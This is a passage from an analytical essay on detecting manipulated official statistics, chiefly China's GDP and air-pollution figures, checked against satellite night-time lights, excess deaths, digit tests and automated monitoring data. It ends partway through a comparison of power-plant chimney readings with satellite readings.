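Economies speed up and slow down, so a growth rate that barely moves attracts suspicion. *The Strategic Logic of China's Economic Data* (2025), by Rhodium Group, a research firm that has long criticised China's data, calls official growth of around 5 per cent every year since 2022 "implausibly steady".

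Emi Nakamura, Jón Steinsson and Miao Liu used data on Chinese families' spending to test whether the steadiness of the official figures was real. Richer families spend a smaller share of their budget on basic food, a relationship economists call an Engel curve. Suppose that in one year families with an income of 100 spend 40 per cent of their budget on food, and families with 110 spend 38 per cent. A year later, official figures show the average family's income rising from 100 to 110 after inflation, but that family still spends 40 per cent on food, as if its income were still 100. Prices have therefore probably risen about 10 per cent more than the official index shows, which would mean real growth was zero.

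Nakamura and colleagues found that the official statistics were a smoothed version of reality. In the 1990s, when inflation was low, the official figures overstated inflation and understated consumption growth. In the 2000s they did the reverse. This fits Dan Wang's remark that the statistics bureau habitually smooths its series. Unlike steady exaggeration, these errors partly cancel over time. Families may also change their eating habits for reasons unrelated to income, such as new supermarkets or changes in the relative price of food, which could distort the study's estimates. The study compares many kinds of purchase, including grain and restaurant meals, instead of relying on food as a whole, but tastes could still shift for several of them at once.

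Local governments borrow and build to reach their growth targets, which would also make actual growth steadier, so steady figures alone are weak evidence of manipulation. Prasad's more useful observation is that China's growth fluctuates before adjustment for inflation but is smooth afterward. The adjustment must be absorbing the fluctuations, so an analyst should look for the error there.

### Recent estimates of Chinese growth

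Outside estimates of China's growth now differ from the official figure by more than the one percentage point that Dollar thought robust, although they also differ from one another. BOFIT (2026), the Bank of Finland's research institute for emerging economies, publishes an alternative growth rate every quarter. Rhodium Group's *China's Economy* (2025) adds up its own estimates of consumption, investment and net exports.

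| Growth on a year earlier, per cent | Official | BOFIT | Rhodium Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 3.0 | | below zero |
| 2024 | 5.0 | | 2.4–2.8 |
| 2025 | 5.0 | about 4 | 2.5–3.0 |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 4.8 | 4.7 | |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 4.5 | 3.3 | |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 4.3 | 3.1 | |

The quarterly figures show the risk of relying on one comparison. BOFIT's estimate was almost identical to the official figure in the third quarter of 2025, but more than a point lower one quarter later. BOFIT's range for the second quarter of 2026 was 1.2 to 4.7 per cent, which includes the official figure of 4.3. That figure was also below the government's target range of 4.5 to 5 per cent, and officials intent on hitting the target every quarter would not have published it.

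Rhodium's case depends mostly on investment. Rhodium estimates that household consumption added 1.7 points to growth in 2025, government consumption about 0.4 and net exports 1.7. These add up to 3.8, so total growth of 2.5 to 3.0 per cent implies that falling investment took away about a point. In the official accounts, investment added 0.9 points in the third quarter, while another official series, fixed-asset investment, fell by 8 per cent. The statistics bureau has offered reasons for the fall but has not explained why it doesn't show up in GDP. The contradiction persisted in 2026. *China's GDP expands 4.6% year-on-year* (Li, 2026) reports official GDP growth of 4.6 per cent for January to September alongside a 7.2 per cent drop in fixed-asset investment.

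The fall in fixed-asset investment does not prove that GDP is wrong, because the investment series has been the less trustworthy of the two for years. In 2015 it exceeded the investment figure in GDP by about 38 per cent of GDP. It includes land purchases and second-hand equipment, which the GDP figure leaves out, but these are far too small to explain the gap. If local governments have begun removing projects that never existed, the series will fall even if construction does not. They may have a reason to, since in December 2025 People's Daily quoted Xi Jinping telling officials to stop inflating growth for the sake of promotion. But at least some of the fall is real, because new housing starts are more than 75 per cent below their 2021 peak and lending has been growing at record low rates.

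Rhodium also argues that no economy has ever grown by 5 per cent a year through years of persistent deflation, as China reports having done for ten consecutive quarters. Deflation makes real growth very sensitive to the price index. According to BOFIT, GDP grew by 3.7 per cent before adjusting for prices in the third quarter of 2025, so the official real growth figure of 4.8 per cent depends on prices having fallen by about one per cent.

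Some alternative estimates cannot detect a constant exaggeration. Yicai Global's *Can We Really Believe China’s GDP Numbers?* built a proxy from trade and a survey of service firms, then fitted it to official growth from 2012 to 2023. A proxy fitted this way normally has the same average as the official series, so it can show lower growth than reported in some years, as this one did for 2012 to 2017, only if it shows higher growth than reported in others.

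Doubts inside China are harder to weigh. In December 2024 Gao Shanwen, chief economist at the state-owned brokerage SDIC Securities, told an audience in Washington that growth might have averaged about 2 per cent over the previous two or three years, when the official number was close to 5. Gao called this speculation. Rhodium Group's *After the Fall* mentions some unnamed Chinese economists who think officials overstated growth by three points in each of three years, which would make the economy about 10 per cent smaller than reported.

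The Wall Street Journal reported in January 2025 that the authorities had barred Gao from speaking in public. The ban is weak evidence that Gao was right, because a government confident in its figures might also punish a prominent doubter. But it gives other Chinese economists a good reason to keep quiet whatever they believe, so their silence is not good evidence that they accept the official figures. The state has discouraged rival estimates before. Prasad recalled a senior official who calculated a different GDP figure and presented it to the State Council. Two weeks later, the statistics bureau wrote to the official that no other institution could legally collect GDP data.

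### Patterns in the digits

Sometimes an outsider has no related series to compare and can look only at the numbers themselves. Many large collections of numbers follow Benford's law, under which the share of numbers whose first digit is *d* is

> P(d) = log₁₀(1 + 1/d)

About 30.1 per cent of the numbers should start with 1, 17.6 per cent with 2, and only 4.6 per cent with 9. Steady growth is the easiest example of why. If a firm's sales rise by 10 per cent a year, they take about 7.3 years to go from 100 to 200, and the first digit is 1 throughout. They take only 1.1 years to go from 900 to 1,000. The whole climb from 100 to 1,000 takes about 24.2 years, so the first digit is 1 for about 30 per cent of that time.

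People who invent numbers tend to spread the first digits too evenly. If 1,000 counties report their industrial output, about 301 of the figures should start with 1 and 46 with 9. A clerk who picked first digits at random would produce about 111 of each, which is too far from the expected counts to be chance.

Benford's law is nearly useless for testing only ten figures. About three should start with 1, but in around 15 per cent of honest sets of ten, one or none will. The test also requires numbers that range over several orders of magnitude, and percentages can't do that. China's official AI penetration rate is above 80 per cent, so it must start with 8 or 9 unless it reaches 100. Under Benford's law, fewer than 10 per cent of numbers start with either digit, but this is no reason to doubt the rate. The test therefore can't be used on a handful of national AI percentages, though it might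 suit a long list of raw quantities, such as the computing capacity of every data centre in a country, if a government published one.

Even a long list of false figures can pass a digit test. If officials multiply every true figure by 1.2, the results follow Benford's law as well as the true figures did. In 2014, the economist Carsten Holz applied digit tests to China's official GDP data and found few anomalies. He concluded that the country's statistics bureau either made little use of its freedom to falsify data or knew about such digit patterns when it did.

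### Deaths missing from the official count

The clearest contradictions between a headline figure and a state's own records come from the Covid-19 pandemic. Ariel Karlinsky and Dmitry Kobak collected weekly, monthly or quarterly counts of deaths from all causes in 103 countries and territories. For each one they used the years 2015 to 2019 to estimate how many people would normally have died in each part of 2020 and 2021, allowing for the season and the long-term trend. They then calculated

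> excess deaths = deaths registered − deaths expected

and divided the result by the number of Covid-19 deaths the government had announced. In many countries the ratio was near one, which suggests that the official toll was about right. Excess deaths in Russia were several times the announced toll. In Tajikistan they were about a hundred times as high.

The contradiction remained public because the two numbers came from different procedures. A family needs a death certificate to bury a relative or settle an inheritance, so deaths are registered regardless of what the health ministry wants to announce. The cause of death is a judgement, which officials can influence by choosing which patients to test or by attributing a death to an existing heart condition. A similar check on AI figures would need a record that firms keep for another reason, such as claims for tax relief on computing equipment.

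A high ratio does not prove that anyone lied. Poor countries lacked tests, and some of the excess deaths were caused by full hospitals rather than the virus. These explanations seem unlikely to account for Tajikistan's ratio, but a ratio of two or three could easily arise without manipulation. The method also works only where the state promptly publishes the death register that could expose it. China, which releases its national death total once a year, was not in the data.

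### Series that stop

When a government stops publishing a series, outsiders can still learn something from the timing. China suspended its youth unemployment rate in August 2023, just after it reached a record 21.3 per cent in June. Governments sometimes suspend a series for ordinary reasons, such as a faulty survey or a budget cut, but those are about as likely in a good year as in a bad one.

In a hypothetical case, a statistics bureau suspends a series in 10 per cent of the years when the next figures would be embarrassing and in 2 per cent of other years, which gives a likelihood ratio of 5. An analyst who thought there was a 30 per cent chance of embarrassing figures should raise it to about 68 per cent on hearing of the suspension. The analyst now has more reason to think the unpublished figures are bad, but has learned nothing about their size.

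The suspension of the youth unemployment rate is better evidence of selective publication than of manipulation. If anything, it suggests that the earlier figures were genuine, because a bureau willing to invent a lower rate would have had no need to stop publishing it. The bureau had also released the unwelcome figure of 21.3 per cent itself.

China's youth unemployment rate has left out students since it returned in December 2023, whereas international standards count students as unemployed if they are available for work and looking for a job. The old rate was therefore closer to what other countries publish. The National Bureau of Statistics argues that a student's main task is to study, which is partly reasonable. The bureau also published the new rate when it rose to 18.9 per cent in August 2025.

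The weakness is in how the bureau introduced the new definition. Statisticians who redefine a series usually publish the old and new versions side by side so that users can measure the break. The bureau published no rate on the old definition after June 2023 and none on the new one before December. A single month with both rates would have let users calculate how much of the fall from 21.3 to 14.9 per cent came from leaving out the students.

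## Night-time lights as a check on reported growth

Outsiders compare GDP with electricity, freight and tax figures, but these mostly come from the same state that publishes GDP, which can revise or withhold them. Foreign satellites can measure a country's light at night whether or not its government cooperates. Economists use this light as a proxy for growth because it moves with growth and is harder for officials to control.

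### What the satellites record

The longest record of night-time lights comes from US Air Force weather satellites, whose sensors are meant to detect moonlit clouds but also pick up city lights. The digital archive starts in 1992. Henderson, Storeygard and Weil (2012) describe how the data are collected and processed in *Measuring Economic Growth from Outer Space*. Each satellite passes over every place on Earth once a night, between 8:30 and 10 pm local time. Government scientists discard observations affected by cloud, bright moonlight, late sunsets in summer, the northern and southern lights, and forest fires. They average the remaining nights in each year, about 39 for a typical place, to produce a grid of squares a little under a kilometre across. Each square has a whole-number brightness value from 0 (dark) to 63 (brightest).

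Light tracks income because people need it for nearly everything they do in the evening. South Korea's average brightness rose by 72 per cent between 1992 and 2008, while its GDP rose by 119 per cent. North Korea's brightness fell by 7 per cent over the same period. The town of Ilakaka in Madagascar was dark until 1998, when people found sapphires nearby, and a cluster of lights grew there over the next five years. Short downturns show up less clearly. Indonesia's GDP fell by 13 per cent in the crisis of 1998, but its lights dimmed by only 6 per cent, perhaps because lamps last for years once installed.

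Economists compare changes in night-time light with changes in GDP because brightness alone is a poor guide to how rich a country is. Bangladesh, for example, is brighter on average than Canada, most of which is empty. Comparing changes largely removes the effects of a country's geography and lighting habits.

### Combining two noisy measures

Henderson and colleagues treat official growth and growth in lights as two imperfect readings of true growth:

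> official growth = true growth + *e*
>
> growth in lights = β × true growth + *u*

Here *e* is the error in the national accounts, β is the elasticity (the percentage by which lights grow when the economy grows by one per cent), and *u* is everything else that changes the recorded light, such as an ageing sensor. The key assumption is that *e* and *u* are unrelated, since mistakes in a statistics office have nothing to do with a satellite's settings.

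To turn light into growth, they regress official growth on growth in lights across many countries:

> lights-based estimate = constant + ψ × growth in lights

"Measuring Economic Growth from Outer Space" estimates that ψ, the coefficient for predicting GDP growth from lights growth, is about 0.3. If one country's lights grew 10 percentage points more than another's, its GDP probably grew about 3 points more. The paper's estimate of β, the effect of true GDP growth on lights growth, is slightly above one. ψ is much lower because, on the paper's estimates, only a little over a third of the variation in lights growth reflects true GDP growth, and a good forecast has to discount the rest. Random errors in official growth figures do not bias ψ, so the researchers could estimate it from the figures they wanted to check, but systematic exaggeration would bias it.

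The best estimate of true growth is then a weighted average:

> best estimate = λ × official growth + (1 − λ) × lights-based estimate
>
> λ = V(lights) / [V(official) + V(lights)]

V is the variance of each estimate's error, so the noisier the lights, the more weight goes to the official figure. Nobody can observe these errors. The data show how much official growth varies, how much lights growth varies, and how closely the two move together, but the model has four unknowns: β and the variances of true growth, *e* and *u*. Henderson and colleagues fill the gap by assuming a value for φ, the share of the variation in official growth that is real. If ρ is the correlation between official growth and lights growth, the weight becomes

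> λ = (φ − ρ²) / (1 − ρ²)

"Measuring Economic Growth from Outer Space" assumes that φ, the share of variation in official growth that reflects true growth, is 0.9 for 83 low- and middle-income countries with better statistics. In the 30 countries that the World Bank rated worst, official growth was more erratic, which lowers φ to 0.59. With ρ², the squared correlation between official growth and growth in lights, at about 0.21, the weight on official growth (λ) is 0.48 for those 30, against 0.85 for the better group. These results depend a good deal on the assumed 0.9. If φ for the better group were 1, the weight on official growth in the worst-rated countries would be 0.56, and if it were 0.6, the weight would be 0.26.

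Averaging the official and lights-based growth figures helps because their errors partly cancel. The team's estimates imply that, from 1992–93 to 2005–06, official growth in the worst-rated countries was typically off by about 1.5 percentage points a year, the lights-based estimate by about 1.4, and the weighted average by about 1.0.

| Average yearly growth, per cent, 1992–93 to 2005–06 | Official | Lights-based | Combined |
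|---|---|---|---|
| Myanmar | 10.0 | 3.3 | 6.5 |
| Vietnam | 7.6 | 5.8 | 6.7 |
| Liberia | 6.8 | 7.0 | 6.9 |
| Iran | 4.0 | 3.7 | 3.9 |
| Burundi | −0.7 | 2.9 | 1.1 |

Myanmar's official figure implies that its economy more than tripled in 13 years, while its night-time lights grew by less than a fifth. Henderson and colleagues note that its rulers would probably have been willing to exaggerate. However, the method pulls any extreme figure towards the middle, and it raised the growth estimate for 13 of the 30 countries. Burundi's lights hardly changed, so its lights-based estimate is almost entirely the constant in the regression. A large correction for one country is therefore weak evidence that anyone lied.

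### Why autocracies report more growth for the same light

Random errors are as likely to be too low as too high, whereas manipulation of growth usually pushes the figure up. Martinez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator’s GDP Growth Estimates?*, looked for that upward lean by comparing democracies with autocracies. The study covers 184 countries from 1992 to 2013. It measures autocracy with the *Freedom in the World* index, in which the US organisation Freedom House scores political rights and civil liberties. In its basic form, the regression is

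> ln(GDP) = a × ln(lights) + b × autocracy + c × [ln(lights) × autocracy] + country effect + year effect + error

Because GDP and lights are in logarithms, *a* is the elasticity of reported GDP with respect to lights in a fully democratic country. The country effect removes permanent differences between countries, such as size or latitude, and the year effect removes anything that affects every country at once, such as a new satellite. The term *b* allows autocracies to report more or less GDP at a given brightness for reasons unrelated to manipulation. The interaction term *c* is the main one of interest because it measures whether the same growth in light goes with more reported growth as a country becomes more autocratic.

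Martinez found that it does. Suppose the elasticity is 0.30 in a democracy and 0.405 in an autocracy, and lights grow by 10 per cent in both. The democracy reports growth of 3 per cent and the autocracy about 4. If true growth is the same in both, the autocracy has multiplied it by

> (a + c × autocracy) / a = 0.405 / 0.30 = 1.35

The main estimate is that autocracies overstate yearly growth by about 35 per cent. The Becker Friedman Institute, an economics research centre at the University of Chicago, gives the example of a true rate of 2 per cent reported as 2.7. The errors compound, so an economy that grows by 5 per cent a year but reports 6.75 will look about 39 per cent too large after twenty years.

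The estimate is relative to democracies, so if they exaggerate growth too, the true overstatement is larger. The regression also cannot detect a government that overstates GDP by the same proportion every year. If reported GDP is always a fifth too high, reported growth is still correct, and the country effect absorbs the difference in level.

### When the gap widens

A larger elasticity can have innocent explanations, so the argument for manipulation depends on the gap widening when officials have more to gain or less to fear from exaggerating growth. *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Estimates?* (Martinez, 2017), an earlier version of the study revised in 2018, describes these tests in detail. It covers 179 countries up to 2008 and gives a lower inflation factor for the most autocratic regimes, between 1.15 and 1.3.

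The most persuasive test uses foreign aid. The World Bank's International Development Association offers grants and cheap loans only to countries below an income threshold, so a government just below it would lose money by exaggerating its country's income. Martinez found that, among countries that started out eligible, autocracies reported more growth than democracies for the same increase in night-time light only after crossing the threshold. Differences in economic structure can't easily explain this, because losing access to cheap loans doesn't suddenly change how much GDP an economy produces for a given amount of light. Liaoning's officials faced a similar cost when Beijing taxed the province on revenue it had invented.

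The gap was also larger in years of weak growth and in the year before an election. Within GDP, it appeared in investment and government spending but not in household consumption, exports or imports. Household surveys and trading partners' records provide some check on consumption and trade, while figures for public spending and investment come largely from the government. In China, the excess of provincial GDP over the national total was also concentrated in investment.

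As expected, the gap was larger in countries without an elected legislature or a constitutional court to constrain the government. It did not appear in countries that had signed up to the International Monetary Fund's Special Data Dissemination Standard, a set of rules on publishing economic data. The rules may make cheating harder, or governments that don't cheat may be more willing to sign up. China joined in 2015, after the period the study covers.

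### Do autocracies simply use light differently?

Night-time light, like electricity use, depends on which industries are growing, since making more steel adds more visible light than writing more software. An autocracy that reported its growth honestly, but grew mainly in industries that give off little light, would therefore report more growth than its lights implied. Martinez tested this explanation by controlling for changes in the mix of industries, the composition of GDP, urbanisation and access to electricity, and the gap remained.

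Chan, Frey and colleagues (2019), in *Political entrenchment and GDP misreporting*, think such controls are not enough, because the link between light and GDP depends on many things that vary by country, such as latitude and evening habits. They gave each of the 132 countries they studied its own elasticity, so anything that permanently made a country's GDP respond more strongly to light no longer counted as manipulation. Their estimates were much lower than Martinez's.

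Chan's approach probably overcorrects. If a government exaggerated growth by 35 per cent every year, the method would attribute the exaggeration to that country's high elasticity and count none of it as manipulation. Martinez's method has the opposite risk of treating real differences between countries as lies. The aid test is useful here because it looks at what changes within the same countries when their incentives change. I am therefore more confident that the gap exists than that it is 35 per cent.

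Chan and colleagues also found misreporting in democracies. A 1 per cent overstatement of growth preceded a rise of about 0.5 per cent in the share of people intending to vote for the government. They found no such pattern in autocracies, where polls and elections mean less. This is compatible with Martinez, who measures how much governments exaggerate rather than whether it makes them popular, but it makes democracies an imperfect benchmark.

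### Where the old sensors fail

The old sensors could not record anything brighter than 63. A city centre that has reached that limit can add towers and shops for years without getting any brighter in the data. Reported GDP then rises while recorded light does not, which looks the same as exaggeration. Only about 0.1 per cent of squares worldwide hit the limit, but they are mostly in rich, dense places that produce a much larger share of output. Henderson and colleagues left out Bahrain and Singapore for this reason. Martinez found that allowing for the limit did not remove the gap.

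At the dim end of the scale, the processing that removes noise also removes faint villages. More than 99 per cent of Mozambique appears dark. Some bright light has little to do with general prosperity. Gas flares at oil wells, for example, produced about 31 per cent of all recorded light in sub-Saharan Africa in 2000. The Air Force also changed the sensors' sensitivity to see clouds better and did not record the changes, so a country can seem to brighten overnight.

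These problems matter more when researchers look at one country than when they average over many. The typical error in a lights-based estimate, 1.4 points a year, is about as large as the exaggeration an outsider would be trying to detect. If a country reports 5 per cent growth and inflates it by 35 per cent, true growth is 3.7 per cent, a difference of 1.3 points. The 1.4-point error is also for growth averaged over 13 years, and estimates for a single year are probably noisier because the noise has no time to cancel out.

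Dividing China's official 2025 growth of 5.0 per cent by 1.35 gives 3.7 per cent, close to the Bank of Finland's estimate of about 4. The match provides almost no confirmation, because the 35 per cent is the average overstatement for autocracies as a group between 1992 and 2013. The result would be 3.7 whether Chinese statisticians had become more or less honest since then.

### The case that China's growth was understated

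Researchers have also concluded from night-time lights that official figures understated China's growth. Clark, Pinkovskiy and Sala-i-Martin (2017), in *China's GDP Growth May be Understated*, used lights as an "impartial referee" between other indicators. The version of the Keqiang index that they tested weights electricity, rail freight and bank loans equally. Nobody had shown that equal weights were right, so they used the lights data to set the weights.

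They compared 27 provinces and groups of provinces from 2004 to 2013 instead of using China's national lights. Growth in national lights had no correlation with official GDP growth from 2005 to 2013, partly because a much more sensitive satellite took over in 2010. A new satellite affects all provinces in the same year, so differences between them remain informative. They regressed each province's lights on its electricity production, rail freight and bank loans. If errors in the lights are unrelated to errors in the indicators, the coefficients are proportional to the weights that best predict true growth. These weights were 59 per cent for loans, 33 per cent for electricity and 8 per cent for freight.

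The new weights changed the growth estimate for late 2015, when the financial press was predicting a "hard landing" for China. Freight had collapsed but lending was still growing quickly. The reweighted index put growth in the last quarter at 8.2 per cent, with a confidence interval of 7.1 to 9.2, against an official rate of 6.6 on the same scale. Adding GDP to the indicators lowered the estimate to 7.2. A version with GDP and the equally weighted index gave 5.9, below the official figure.

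The finding that reported growth was understated depends mostly on bank loans, which Chen and colleagues had dropped from their own indicators. Lending can grow without adding to output when firms borrow to repay old debts. Clark and colleagues worried that loans might finance construction that gives off unusually large amounts of light for its value, but the weight on loans barely changed when they controlled for the output of agriculture, industry and services.

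A bigger limitation is that they fitted the index to official GDP growth from 2005 to 2012, so, as with Yicai Global's proxy, any steady exaggeration in those years carried over into their estimates. If officials had overstated growth by 35 per cent throughout, the estimate of 8.2 per cent would correspond to true growth of about 6.1 per cent. The study is therefore good evidence against a sudden collapse in 2015 but weak evidence on whether officials had overstated growth all along. Martinez's earlier version addresses that longer period. After its correction for manipulation, the Chinese economy grows to a little under 2.5 times its starting size, compared with more than 3.3 times in the official data.

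### Newer sensors

A better instrument, VIIRS, has recorded lights since April 2012. It measures the actual amount of light, detects fainter sources and does not saturate over city centres, which fixes most of the faults that Henderson and colleagues listed. But it passes over after midnight, when many shops and offices are dark. It also cannot detect blue light, so a city that replaces orange street lamps with white LEDs can appear to dim while its economy grows.

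The series from the old satellites that Martinez and Clark used ends in 2013, and it is hard to join to the newer one because the two instruments overlap only briefly. Much of the published evidence still comes from the old series. *Lost in Translation?*, a critical review of how economists use night lights, lists 30 articles in economics journals that relied on it. The 35 per cent gap may have changed since 2013, especially in China, where the national statistics bureau has since taken over the calculation of provincial GDP from local governments.

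### Growth that gives off no light

An AI system that writes software, schedules deliveries or helps a bank reject bad loans can raise output without adding to night-time light. Some AI may reduce light, since robots can work in an unlit factory. Data centres use a lot of electricity but turn very little of it into visible light, and analysts need detailed images of the buildings to find them.

Lights can therefore help test whether reported growth happened, but not how much of it came from AI. Suppose a government reports growth of 6 per cent and attributes one percentage point of it to AI. If lights and other proxies suggest 4 per cent, the total is probably too high, but AI could still have contributed the full percentage point or nothing. Even a perfect measure of growth would not show AI's contribution, because it would not show how fast the economy would have grown without AI. The typical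 error in a lights-based estimate is also larger than one percentage point.

The spread of AI could also weaken the test. If more of an economy's growth comes from software and better decisions, honest governments will increasingly report growth that their lights do not show. The gap that Martinez found would then be less useful as a sign of manipulation, especially if autocracies adopt AI faster than democracies do. An analyst could partly correct for this by comparing lights only with the output of industries that still need more light to grow, such as steel, construction and retail. But officials could then exaggerate software output instead, which cannot be checked against satellite data.

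## Pollution and emissions figures checked against instruments

Night-time light follows economic growth only loosely, so it can rarely show that one country's figure for one year is wrong. Instruments work much better for checking pollution figures, because officials are reporting amounts of a physical substance. Burning coal releases sulphur dioxide, soot and carbon dioxide, and the wind carries them to where others can measure them. A foreign embassy can put a monitor on its roof, and a satellite can measure how much sunlight a city's airborne particles block or scatter.

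Pollution readings are also plentiful. A city that reports every day for ten years produces about 3,650 figures to test, while a province that reports annual growth produces ten. Because the law sets pollution limits, outsiders also know which readings officials would rather avoid.

### Beijing's "blue sky days"

From June 2000 large Chinese cities published a daily Air Pollution Index that ran up to 500. Each city averaged its readings of sulphur dioxide, nitrogen dioxide and PM10 (particles up to 10 micrometres across) over 24 hours and across its monitoring stations. It converted each average into an index value and reported the highest. Days with a value of 100 or less met the national standard and counted as "blue sky days". A value of 100 meant 150 micrograms per cubic metre for PM10, which was usually the worst of the three pollutants. Beijing counted 100 blue sky days in 1998 and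 286 in 2010.

In *Seeing Through the Smog*, environmental consultant Steven Andrews examined readings from Beijing's individual stations. In 2003, they were about equally likely to fall just below the limit of 100 or just above it. In 2007, there were 191 readings of 100 and none of 101. Other cities had stranger figures. In 2000, Xi'an reported 21 days between 96 and 100 and 20 days between 101 and 105. In 2007, it reported 48 days in the lower range and none in the higher. If a day near the limit is equally likely to land on either side, the 2007 result is as unlikely as tossing 48 heads in a row.

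Two other changes made Beijing's air look cleaner. In 2006 the city dropped its two stations in heavy traffic and added three away from traffic, and in 2008 it began using stations beyond the sixth ring road, 15 to 20 kilometres from the centre. Andrews calculated in *Beijing's hazardous blue sky* that the old network would have recorded about 215 blue sky days in 2010, about 71 fewer than the city reported. The central government had also relaxed some of the standards in 2000, raising the annual limit for nitrogen dioxide from 40 to 80 micrograms per cubic metre. Beijing's 2006 average of 66 was therefore within the new limit but 65 per cent above the old one.

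These changes affect different parts of a reported figure. The relaxed limit changed a definition, though the change was hard to notice because the environment ministry's website still linked to the old standard. The cluster of readings at exactly 100 looks like manipulation. Moving the stations is harder to classify, because every reading from the new sites could be accurate even though the trend compares different places. Du Shaozhong, a senior official at Beijing's environmental bureau, denied that the bureau had stopped using its two most polluted stations. According to Dialogue Earth's *Battle of the blue skies*, Andrews answered with documents from official archives.

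The US embassy's air readings, the most famous challenge to Beijing's pollution figures, were weaker evidence of manipulation than they seemed. From 2008 the embassy posted hourly readings of PM2.5, the finer particles that reach deep into the lungs. Andrews compared these with the city's figures for January 2010 to October 2011. Beijing called the air good or excellent on nearly 80 per cent of days, while the embassy's readings were above the American standard on over 80 per cent. But Beijing did not publish PM2.5, and its labels were far more lenient than the American standard. The embassy's PM2.5 readings averaged about 85 per cent of the city's PM10 readings, which is physically possible because PM10 includes the finer particles. The embassy data therefore showed mainly that Beijing published the wrong measure for judging health risks.

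### A test for missing readings just above the limit

In *Effortless Perfection*, Ghanem and Zhang (2013) devised a formal test for the suspicious cluster of readings and applied it to 113 cities for 2001 to 2010. They used confidential daily concentration data for each pollutant, obtained from the Chinese government.

Cities had a clear reason to shave readings. Air quality was the largest single item in an annual environmental ranking of cities. Between 2006 and 2010 a city with automated monitors earned up to 20 points for it, calculated as

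> points = 20 × (share of blue sky days − 30%) / 55%

A city received the full 20 points when 85 per cent of its days were blue sky days. Below that level, each additional blue sky day was worth about a tenth of a point. The average share over the decade was 84.6 per cent.

The test, which the economist Justin McCrary devised, looks for a sudden drop in the number of readings at the limit. The researcher sorts a city's daily PM10 readings into narrow bins and fits one smooth curve to the bins below 150 micrograms and another to those above. If nobody interferes, the two curves should meet at the limit, because a day of 149 is about as likely as a day of 151. The test statistic is the gap between them:

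> θ = ln(height of the curve just above the limit) − ln(height just below it)

Suppose the curves give 30 days in the microgram just below the limit and 15 in the microgram just above it. Then θ is ln(15) − ln(30), or about −0.69. Dividing θ by its standard error shows whether chance could explain the gap. Ghanem and Zhang flagged a city when the result was below −1.645, which should happen to about 5 per cent of honest cities.

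A city can actually reduce pollution by closing factories when the air gets bad, and this will produce more days somewhat below the limit of 150. The weather would still scatter those days on both sides of the limit, so the curve would have a smooth bulge but no sudden jump at 150. This argument depends on officials being unable to control air quality precisely, which seems a safe assumption for a city with thousands of polluters.

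The researchers needed concentrations because the published index can create a false gap in the readings at the limit, an index value of 100. For sulphur dioxide, one index point covers 2 micrograms below the limit but 6.5 above it, so unmanipulated readings would be about three times as dense just above the limit. For PM10, a point covers 2 micrograms on both sides, so Andrews's counts are mostly unaffected.

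Ghanem and Zhang flagged 61 cities for suspected manipulation, including Beijing, Tianjin and Chongqing, and found no evidence of it in 50 others, including Shanghai. Chance alone would account for five or six of the flagged cities. They found no comparable gap for sulphur dioxide or nitrogen dioxide, which rarely kept a city from recording a blue sky day. Suspicious reporting was also more likely on days with little wind and good visibility, when pollution builds up but residents are least likely to notice a false reading. Officials may not have needed to invent numbers. A daily PM10 average required only 12 hours of valid data, so a city could discard its worst hours and blame faulty equipment.

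The test misses a city that subtracts 50 micrograms from every reading, because the whole curve moves to the left and leaves no gap at the limit. Like the test on growth targets, it also reveals little about how much a city hid.

### What changed when monitoring became automatic

China removed some of this discretion between 2012 and 2014, when it connected city monitoring stations to a national network that sent readings to the central government in real time. Before that, local environmental bureaus collected the readings and submitted them without outside validation. The new system also compared readings from neighbouring stations and raised an alert when they were inconsistent.

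*Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2020) compares readings from just before and just after the exact date of the switch to automation in 123 cities with 654 stations, adjusting for season and weather. Reported PM10 jumped by about 35 micrograms per cubic metre, or 35 per cent of the average after automation. The equipment and method for measuring PM10 had not changed.

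Neither satellite measurements of particles nor the monitors at US consulates showed a jump at the switch, so the air itself did not get worse. Reported sulphur dioxide did not change significantly and reported nitrogen dioxide rose by only 6 per cent, as one would expect if officials had mainly adjusted the pollutant that decided their score. The new system also required 20 hours of valid data a day instead of 12, but Greenstone and colleagues found that this rule could not produce the jump on its own. The gap at the legal limit also disappeared after the switch.

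They also trained a neural network on post-automation readings to predict PM10 from satellite and weather data, then applied it to the earlier years. It estimated that the true level before automation was 29 per cent above the reported one. This implies that officials had left out a little over a fifth of the pollution, somewhat less than the immediate jump suggests.

The jump varied widely between cities. Of the 74 that could be analysed individually, 33 showed significant under-reporting, and in 12 the estimated jump was above 75 micrograms. Under-reporting was worse in poorer cities and in more polluted ones. Ghanem and Zhang found the opposite pattern for income, with more significant gaps at the limit in richer cities. Richer cities may have lowered a few readings to just under the limit while poorer ones lowered their readings across the board, a change that would show up only in the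 automation study. This explanation is a guess, since the two studies also cover different years and cities.

After automation made false readings harder to produce, some officials tampered with the instruments. Caixin Global's *Northern China Chokes on Fake Emissions Data* (2017) reports that police arrested five environmental officials in Xi'an for sabotaging air-quality detectors, including by stuffing them with cotton yarn. The country's top court and prosecutors then made tampering with monitoring equipment a crime. Dialogue Earth had reported in 2015 that the environment ministry was starting a two-year investigation into manipulated air data. But stuffing yarn into a detector is riskier than typing a lower number and affects only one station at a time, so tampering probably distorts national figures much less than the old reporting did.

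Foreign monitors still give different results. Jesse Turiel and Robert Kaufmann found statistically significant differences between local government stations and US diplomatic monitors in five cities, according to *Air pollution data in five Chinese cities differs for local VS US* (2021). This alone is weak evidence of manipulation, because two monitors in different parts of a city will usually differ somewhat. Tighter measurement may also lead to cheating on other figures. *E vs G Environmental Policy and Earnings Manipulation in China*, a 2025 conference paper, links the automatic network to companies manipulating their reported earnings.

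### Power plants that looked after their own monitors

Chinese power plants also report automatically, but the monitors are in their own chimneys. From the end of 2013 more than 14,000 firms had to upload hourly readings to public websites. In July 2014 the sulphur dioxide limit for existing coal plants fell from 400 to 200 milligrams per cubic metre of chimney gas in most places, and to 50 in "key regions", which were heavily polluted and populous.

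Karplus, Zhang and Almond (2018), in *Quantifying coal power plant responses to tighter SO2 emissions standards in China*, compared chimney readings from 256 plants in four provinces with readings from a NASA satellite. The satellite measures all the sulphur dioxide over an area, whatever its source, so they limited the comparison to 35 fairly isolated plants, each with at least half of the power capacity within 35 kilometres. Because other factories and homes also burn coal, the satellite should detect a smaller percentage fall in sulphur dioxide than the chimney monitors.

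| Change after July 2014, isolated plants | Chimney monitors | Satellite |
|---|---|---|
| All regions | −37% | −18% |
| Less strict regions (limit 200) | −33% | −21% |
| Key regions (limit 50) | −51% | close to zero |

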